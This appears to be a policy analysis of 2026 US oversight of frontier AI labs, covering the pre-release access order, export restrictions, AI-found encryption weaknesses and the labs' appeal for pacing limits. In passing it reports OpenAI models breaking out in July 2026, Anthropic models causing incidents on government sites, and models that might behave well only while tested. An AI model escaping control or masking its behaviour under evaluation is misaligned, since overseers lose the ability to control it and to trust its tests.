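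The White House was soon negotiating to use Mythos across the federal government, and even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help or harm national security (Axios, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, planned to sound out Amodei about the model on 17 April (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). The meeting took place while the administration was seeking wider access (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the two sides might discuss advance access for government agencies (cited in AI Magazine, *Inside Anthropic CEO's Mythos Talk with the White House*). Six weeks later, advance access was the core of an executive order, but the reports don't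 establish which side suggested the idea.

According to Transformer, by early June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, possibly with several Anthropic employees working inside the agency. This work would have shown the NSA how good the model was at hacking, so the agency probably had the best independent evidence in the government. But it may have needed Anthropic's staff to get that evidence, and using Mythos for attacks would have given it its own reasons to keep everyone else from having the model.

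### The government's own testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is supposed to test frontier models for the government. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has tested models under voluntary agreements with labs since 2024.

CAISI has had little money. Congress's 2024 spending law allowed up to $10 million for the institute. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year, Transformer reported. That is the same as the most Anthropic could have received in a year under its Pentagon contract, and less than the super PAC Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised by April.

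CAISI also competes with the labs for staff, and it lost its first director to Anthropic. Saif Khan, who was a technology adviser in the Biden administration and so isn't a neutral judge, told Politico that the Trump administration had done "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work" and called its approvals "almost vibes-based", according to the trade publication PYMNTS. The White House didn't seem to be counting on CAISI. Its first plan for reviewing models, which the New York Times described in May, would have given first access to agencies such as the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Those agencies know hacking well, but a new model can be dangerous in other ways.

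The executive order that Trump signed in June addresses part of the problem by providing for a government benchmark to measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold in cybersecurity. A Just Security analysis called this a sturdy foundation for reviewing models. Officials who write their own tests depend less on the lab, because the lab can't choose tests that make its model look good. However, the benchmark covers only cybersecurity, and a lab can decline to take part.

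### From a canceled signing to an export letter

In the spring Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. In May Trump pulled a draft of the order hours before the signing ceremony because he worried it would slow American companies in their race with China. Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived it about a week later, Transformer reported. David Sacks, who had led the attempts to stop the order, then presented it as a win. The version Trump signed on 2 June gives officials up to 30 days with a new model before its release, compared with 90 in the earlier draft.

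In AI 2027, the argument about China protects OpenBrain from the government for most of 2027, but in May 2026 it protected the real labs for about a week. Senior officials overcame it in a dispute that was mainly among themselves.

OpenAI promised to comply, but that same week it published a policy blueprint under which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could not "approve or block deployments". The order instead made evaluation optional, and before the end of the month officials were holding back deployments anyway.

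The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the export letter that took two models off the market.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary early access |
| 12 June | Commerce requires export licenses for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both |
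| 26 June | At the government's request, OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners; Commerce lets Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to approved organizations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores both models |
| 8 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| 3 August | Officials announce that the framework for early access is finished but don't publish it |
| 4 August | AI companies meet officials at the White House to discuss it |

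The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, explained that Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5. The government restricted both, so any changes Anthropic made to prepare Fable for the public did not reassure officials enough.

OpenAI delayed its launch at officials' request. Altman called the request "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI also objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", according to Stratfor, a geopolitical intelligence company. The delay lasted 12 days, and Anthropic's models were off the general market for 19. Both periods were shorter than the 30 days the order allows, so the delays did limited damage. However, neither company could have known at the start that its delay would be this short.

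The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other lab, which would explain why the government only had to ask OpenAI. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the result as involuntary pre-approval. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reaches a similar conclusion.

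A licensing law normally requires a company to ask before it acts, lets officials refuse, sets standards for refusing, and allows the company to appeal. In June the labs had to ask and officials could refuse, but nobody had published any standards or a way to appeal. The arrangement is harsher than a licensing law for a lab that complies, because officials can refuse for any reason. It may be weaker against a lab that resists, since a court would probably examine closely whether offering access to a model counts as exporting it. Anthropic withdrew its models instead of testing that question in court.

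In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration about these gaps. They wanted to know what standards it uses to judge a model a security risk, what legal authority it has for the export orders, which agencies decide, and what recourse companies have, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. They also warned that sudden restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models.

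Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gioino that price explains most of the move to Chinese models. DoorDash, for example, plans to keep sensitive work with an American provider and send routine analysis to much cheaper Chinese models. Bresnick agreed that unpredictable rules make things worse. The labs gain structural power when officials believe that a restriction will send customers to China. If customers leave mainly over price, officials have less reason to avoid restrictions.

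### Who wrote the framework

The order required officials to write a framework for early access. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits, according to Politico reporting summarized by Gioino. A White House official said the administration was also consulting "many more" companies. On 3 August the administration said it had met its deadline, but it did not disclose the terms, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

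The government wrote the terms and the three leading labs edited them. Outsiders cannot compare the draft with the final version, which would help show how much the labs influenced it. The labs may have rewritten the definition of a covered model, or only corrected a few technical errors. The secrecy also makes it hard for smaller developers to know whether the rules suit the three companies that edited them. The Center for American Progress notes that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also developing frontier models.

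The labs gained from the order in some ways. Its maximum wait was 60 days shorter than in the draft that Trump pulled, but this isn't good evidence of lobbying because Trump had his own worries about delay. Participation stayed voluntary on paper. Another Just Security analysis suggests looking at how such an order empowers industry and the White House together instead of how it restricts industry. Companies often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest, and a lab might want to tell customers that the government has examined its model.

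But the labs also became more exposed to the President. The Center for American Progress points out that he could let one company release a model while holding back a competitor's, or count the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" and leave out the Democrats. These cases are hypothetical, but they would be hard to detect because officials don't explain their decisions, and a lab that suspected favoritism would have no published standard to cite. On the evidence so far, the companies influenced the details of a system that a group of officials had decided to build.

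### Whether AI 2027 foresaw the fight over Fable

When Scott Alexander introduced AI 2040 in July, he credited AI 2027 with predicting "something like the fight over Fable". As evidence, a footnote on Astral Codex Ten cited a post he had written about AI 2027 in April 2025, a few days after the scenario came out. In that post, he predicted that people would be frightened by AI hacking before AI biological weapons, and that governments would then face intense pressure to step in. He doubted that they would fully nationalize the companies, but expected the companies to end up "in the same bucket as uranium miners, Middle Eastern fertilizer factories, etc".

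Hacking did come first, and the pressure followed within weeks of the Mythos announcement. The Commerce Department then used an export license, a tool governments apply to dangerous goods, and left the company in private hands. Alexander's post deserves considerable credit because he wrote it 14 months before the letter. He was less accurate about models that anyone can download. He thought governments would restrict them unless developers could guarantee that nobody could train them to hack, but in August 2026 American companies were still freely adopting Chinese ones.

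The scenario itself was a worse guide to 2026 than the post. In AI 2027, OpenBrain and the White House never fight over a release, even of a model that could help terrorists. A reader relying on the story would have expected officials to worry about hacking and to add security guards at the lab, but would have had no reason to expect the government to pull a product already on sale.

### Secret discoveries about encryption

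In December, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. Encryption depends on problems that are quick to set and extremely slow to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that someone has multiplied together. The labs kept their methods secret, so the public couldn't check the claim.

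The announcement was confusing, partly because Anthropic had just published separate research. On 30 November, Anthropic described a theoretical attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards meant to protect data from future quantum computers. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to these standards, citing what AI companies had disclosed. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reasonably linked the NSA's warning to Anthropic's published attack, but the next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained that the two were separate (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

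| Agency | Source of its information | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Private disclosures from AI companies | Told sensitive networks to speed up immediately |
| NIST | Anthropic's published papers on the newer standards | Assessed the papers and kept its standards |
| NCSC | The NSA, through classified channels | Called the secret discovery "valid" and kept its 2030 deadline |

NIST's case was the easiest because Anthropic had published its papers, including the proofs, and NIST or anyone else could assess them. Independent cryptographers concluded within days that the attack wasn't practical. Anthropic was more cautious about the long run and said it had become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards.

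The NSA hasn't described how it checked the secret discoveries, but checking them would be fairly easy. If a lab has found a faster way to recover a private key, the NSA can create a key pair, give the lab only the public key and see whether the lab's method recovers the private key. If the method is still too slow to run, the agency would have to check the mathematics, which is one of its specialties. The NSA probably did some of this before it disturbed its most sensitive customers, but the public can't confirm that.

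Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that questions about who made it were "for NSA". Martin's account doesn't make clear whether British mathematicians had checked the work or the NCSC was relying on its American partner. Britain responded with less urgency than the United States. The NCSC still wants organizations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, advised a "measured approach" for most users. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the most about the weaknesses, moved their own deadline to the first half of 2027.

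Some private companies also knew more than the public did. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote "we were briefed on something" and told people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of encryption in use (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight technology companies, including Cloudflare and both labs, backed the NSA's advice that night. In a separate statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin's price fell sharply that week, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

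The two labs confirmed the discoveries on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the White House circulated the statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, who leads its AI task force. It also reported that an official told reporters people didn't need to hoard food.

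Officials and labs had good reasons to coordinate after a week of mixed messages, and to keep the methods from attackers. But the labs also used the statement confirming their discoveries to argue against slowing down research, and the White House passed it on. The labs cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She may well be right.

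### Whether officials checked or deferred

Whether officials could check a lab's claim depended on what the lab was claiming. With Mythos and the encryption weaknesses, the labs told officials that a model could do something dangerous, which officials can test because one successful attack proves it. The NSA had the skill and access to test both claims, and it used Mythos itself. Other agencies mostly relied on the NSA or Anthropic. Officials also had little reason to suspect exaggeration in December, since neither lab was selling a product based on the discoveries.

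A claim that a model is safe is much harder to check. Failed attacks don't prove that a better one wouldn't work, and a model might behave well only during tests. The fictional President accepts this kind of assurance in August 2027, when OpenBrain tells him that its systems are obedient. The June restrictions on Anthropic are the nearest real test, because officials refused to accept a lab's judgment that its model was ready for the public. But a cautious official can hold back a model without understanding it, and needs real evidence only when deciding to release it. The administration hasn't published the evidence that persuaded it to allow the release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

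### What control over releases leaves out

The June order gives officials time with a model before a lab launches it, so it does not apply when a lab keeps a model for internal use. Kasten called the government's view of this internal use "the bigger question". The encryption discoveries show why it matters, since they came from models that neither company had released.

For example, suppose the fictional lab Halden finishes a model on 1 March, tells the government about it on 1 April and releases it on 1 May, after officials have taken their full 30 days. Halden's researchers have used the model for two months. If it makes them one and a half times as productive, they have done three months' work. Halden has lost a month of sales to the review, but the review did not slow its research. It may even have helped the research by freeing computers that would have been serving customers. By June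 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to company data that Transformer cited, so such internal use was already valuable.

A long delay would eventually affect development by reducing the money a lab has to spend on it, but delays of 12 and 19 days are too short for that. Export controls can affect development more directly. The June letter covered foreign employees, so Anthropic needed a license to let some of its own staff use the two models. If officials had kept that rule in place for a year, it could have slowed research at any lab that employs many foreign scientists. It would have been a crude restriction, because it excluded people by nationality while American employees could continue the same work.

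In the autumn officials began to ask for commitments about what happens inside the labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December the companies accepted deadlines for it (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each will have an internal team to monitor model safety, will hire an outside auditor and will announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each will adopt minimum standards for those controls and try to hold a meeting of independent board members to review its compliance.

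An auditor with access to unreleased models could tell officials things that a review before launch would not. But the accord is voluntary, each company hires its own auditor, and the auditors have no deadline. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would instead have CAISI license auditors, who would judge both whether a lab's precautions against catastrophe are adequate and whether the lab follows them. The draft didn't require a lab to act on the auditor's advice, though an aide to Trahan told Transformer the final bill would. The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats signaled they would oppose it.

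Officials may be trying to influence development without any of this. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared a covert NSA effort to "a secret regulatory regime". If the NSA has been asking labs to slow down, it has reached further into development than the June order does. But it can only ask about models it knows about, and the order doesn't require labs to report models they use only in-house.

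## AI company leaders ask for limits and the President refuses, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, the leaders of the largest AI labs asked the government to limit how fast they could build AI, and President Trump refused. Such limits on the speed of frontier AI development are usually called pacing. In the disputes over military contracts and model releases, by contrast, officials put pressure on labs that wanted to carry on as they were.

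### From a staff letter to a joint appeal

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to help develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signers wanted to be able to slow down if AI advanced faster than they could handle, but they weren't yet asking anyone to do so. Fortune (2026) suggested that the careful wording might reflect that summer's politics, since officials had just held back models made by Anthropic and OpenAI.

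The labs needed outside help because each expected its rivals to keep going if it stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) named the problem in its title: everyone would be better off holding back, but each party does better by competing. On 4 September, a letter published on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urged the labs to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with independent checks.

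Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match him, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk also backed the idea. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four labs all backed it within nine hours.

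### How the administration answered

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had stated the administration's main objection four days before Amodei's essay. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Reporters asked Trump about the appeal on 13 September at his resort in Ireland. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*). The next day he called the efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy". House Speaker Mike Johnson mostly deferred to him, while Democrats and a few Republicans wanted to act, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

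David Sacks, the investor and former AI czar who still co-chaired the President's science and technology council, also replied on 13 September. He told the labs that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he rejected the two things they might want in return: an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets injured customers sue.

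Vice President JD Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The article was skeptical of these requests because nobody involved had named a model whose release would be delayed as a result. On 15 September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion, according to Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

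On 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, then signed the voluntary White House accord with six companies. He called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's audits and internal controls resemble the rules Anthropic proposed in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would have required labs to hire independent evaluators and publish regular risk reports. But the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps.

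Relations between AI companies and the administration worsened in October. On 8 October, Anthropic told officials that its models had caused safety incidents on government websites. Amodei had not mentioned the incidents at the September meeting. "They were hiding the ball," one official said in *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic said it had briefed the White House once its reviews were complete. AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, which the administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

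Lab leaders asked for limits again on 30 November. Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to develop the next one. He also asked for government power to block training or releases. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards before passing each limit. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that no new laws had passed in the eleven weeks since the first essay.

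### Why rivals may need legal cover to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why a joint pause might break it:

1. *Slowing down alone is legal.* Section 1 applies only to agreements. But a lab that stops by itself mostly changes which lab is in front.
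2. *Courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever the reason for them.* They weigh the benefits and harms of most deals between competitors, but usually not of deals to limit output.
3. *A joint pause looks like a limit on output,* because the labs would promise each other not to develop or release products.
4. *Safety is a weak defense.* An engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".
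5. *Many people can sue.* Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. A friendly President therefore can't protect the labs just by telling his own lawyers to leave them alone.

A court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on the general public, but a lab's lawyers would still have to tell it to expect years of litigation.

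The details that make a pause work also make it look more like a conspiracy. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a lab stop work when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and that its competitors then pause similar work. For anyone to trust this, the labs need firm commitments, notices to each other and penalties for cheating, and a plaintiff could use all of these to prove that an agreement exists. Felstead thinks it would be legally safer for each lab to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, though one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's product.

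Antitrust scrutiny of such deals is justified because they can raise the labs' profits at their customers' expense. Suppose the fictional lab Halden earns $10 billion a year from its current model and spends $6 billion training the next one. If it stops training alone, its customers gradually leave for a better model. If every lab stops for a year, Halden keeps its customers and saves $6 billion. The pause would also give the world a year to work on safety, and an outsider couldn't tell from the agreement whether the labs wanted safety or profit.

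Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC issue guidance on safety coordination, or that Congress require every frontier developer to stop at set danger thresholds. The two agencies have already opened an inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors. If Congress passed such a law, the labs would need no waiver, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead opposes any general exemption. A waiver might not be enough, because *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) found that labs also worry about regulators abroad, whom Washington can't bind.

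Sacks's advice is hard to follow legally, because he told the labs to "agree" not to build superintelligence and Section 1 covers agreements. He may have meant that each lab should stop on its own, or that nobody would sue. But two days later, the head of an agency that brings such cases said everyone should be suspicious.

### What an approval process would give the leaders

Sacks objected to Amodei's November plan for a different reason. He wrote that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies that adapt many small models could not. If each new model needed $30 million of testing and paperwork, the expense for one model would be 0.3 percent of Halden's revenue and 60 percent of the revenue of a startup with $50 million in sales.

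Approval could help the leaders in two other ways. A lab whose model had passed a government review could cite that in court if an injured customer sued. An agency with the power to approve newcomers could also keep rejecting them. Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years.

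Lawmakers could reduce these problems by exempting small developers, but safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. The proposals also differ a lot in whom they would hurt.

| Proposal | Effect on a leading lab | Effect on a smaller competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and risk assessments | A minor cost | A heavy cost, unless the law exempts it |
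| 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Slows its own research | Little, until it has a model that good |
| Shared limit on capability | Gives up the chance to pull further ahead | Gains time to catch up |
| Antitrust waiver | Can save money on training without losing customers | May face a group of leaders acting together |

The charge of regulatory capture fits the audits and the waiver fairly well, but it mostly doesn't fit the waiting period and the capability limit, because those burden the leaders more than anyone else.

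### Whether the labs simply lack influence over Trump

The refusal could mean that the labs have little influence over the President. Four of the industry's most valuable companies wanted the same thing at the same time and got nothing binding. One of them belongs to Musk, who had helped fund Trump's election and sat next to him at the White House lunch on 29 September.

Congress's inaction adds little evidence. Research on lobbying suggests that policy on a typical issue has about a 12 percent chance of changing in a year, which implies only about a 3 percent chance in eleven weeks. Trump's refusal is better evidence, because he could have helped without Congress by asking the Justice Department for guidance on safety agreements.

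The labs had some influence in 2026. Three of them edited the government's framework for early access to models, and officials cleared their delayed models within three weeks. But Trump already wanted American companies to release models quickly. Of the requests described here, only the one for limits required him to change his mind, and he refused it.

The labs' warning was also harder to check than their discoveries about encryption. Nobody can test a forecast that AI agents will take over the internet in six months, so a President who doesn't want to believe it can dismiss it. The labs made it easier to dismiss by both warning of doom and promising prosperity, sometimes in the same appearance, as lawmakers complained to Curi.

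### Whether the request was an attempt at capture

Critics on the left and the right thought the administration was correct to refuse. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the exemption request a "ruse" and proposed another way to structure safety talks. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argued that big companies did not need to capture the regulations because they had created them.

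Several facts support this reading. The exemption companies sought in October was broad. Anthropic then published a draft safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, a step it had mostly opposed, and one of its senior policy officials later walked back parts of the bill. The New York legislator Alex Bores said OpenAI's proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to block state regulation. In December, five days after Altman and Brockman proposed limits, both labs used their discoveries about encryption to argue against slowing legitimate research.

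But the labs also made sacrifices they could have avoided. Anthropic delayed its releases and put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in late September over safety concerns. More than a thousand employees had asked for pacing tools before the chief executives made their joint appeal, and many could have stayed quiet without anyone noticing. These sacrifices are small next to a cartel's possible profits, so they don't settle the question of motive.

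The labs' request produced no policy, so under Wei and colleagues' definition it was at most an attempt at capture. Whether the refusal was proper depends on what the officials who refused did next. An official who took the danger seriously but feared a cartel could have offered a law that bound every lab and included no waiver. Amodei proposed roughly that in November, and Sacks objected to its fixed costs. Sacks might be right about both plans, but by then he had rejected both a waiver and a mandate. Trump talked about beating China and said the dangers wouldn't happen, but he hardly mentioned competition between companies.

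### Whether other companies had already won

The third reading is that another part of the industry got what it wanted. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the competing AI companies, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, sat on Trump's other side at the September lunch. Investors in smaller AI companies gain from a fast and lightly regulated market, and Sacks, who had tried to stop the June order on early access to models, is one of them.

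There is no public evidence that Huang or any investor asked Trump to reject the appeal. Trump didn't need much persuading, since his Treasury Secretary had ruled out a pause before Amodei published. The sides also overlap, since Brockman, a main backer of the pro-industry super PAC Leading the Future, co-wrote OpenAI's November proposal for limits.

Structural power explains the refusal better than lobbying does. Spending on data centers had sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, and Trump praised the executives for the growth. Officials' fear of harming that growth usually protects companies from restrictions they oppose, but it could also lead officials to refuse restrictions that companies want. The chief executives benefit from this power when they want less regulation, but they don't control it.

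### What would separate the three readings

The three explanations predict different records, some of which may become public.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The labs have little hold on Trump | White House papers from before 12 September that already rule out limits | Trump accepts a limit he had opposed after the labs press him |
| The request was attempted capture | A draft exemption that covers prices or has no end date | The labs keep backing a binding law with no waiver and lighter duties for small firms |
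| Other companies had already won | Contacts with Nvidia, Meta or investors just before an official changed position | Trump also refuses those companies when he disagrees with them |

On present evidence, the first explanation best fits Trump's own decision, because he and Bessent gave the same reason, China, before and after the labs asked for limits. The capture argument explains more about how Sacks and Ferguson answered. If Democrats pass a narrow pacing bill in the new Congress and Trump vetoes it, the President was probably the obstacle. If the bill dies in committee after a campaign by chip makers and investors, the third explanation becomes much stronger.

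### Roles the scenarios didn't expect

In the AI Futures Project's stories from 2025, executives argue for speed and officials eventually try to slow development. In AI 2027's race ending, OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President not to stop by arguing that they are winning. In September 2026 President Trump made that argument himself when he explained why he hadn't wanted to cooperate much with China: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" In the story about a chief executive's secret rise to power, the executive warns that oversight would help China, while in 2026 Bessent used much the same warning to argue against the executives.

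The scenarios therefore got the two sides' preferences wrong, and possibly their power too. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop, but its leaders don't. The difference may be partly due to how close the real race is. OpenBrain leads its American rivals by months, so it could slow down without falling behind them, and asking the government to restrain everyone would mostly give away its lead. Labs that are a month or two apart can't slow down safely unless the others do too, which gives them a reason to want the government to enforce limits on all of them.

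The AI Futures Project also expected incidents to frighten Presidents, as an escaped AI did in a few of its exercises. When OpenAI's models broke out in July 2026, the labs' staff and some senators were alarmed, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation. Two months later, however, Trump was dismissing the danger. In AI 2040, governments impose a slowdown, and a determined President can overcome companies' reluctance. A version based on the autumn of 2026 would start with companies that had at least asked for limits, and would have to explain why the President changed his mind.
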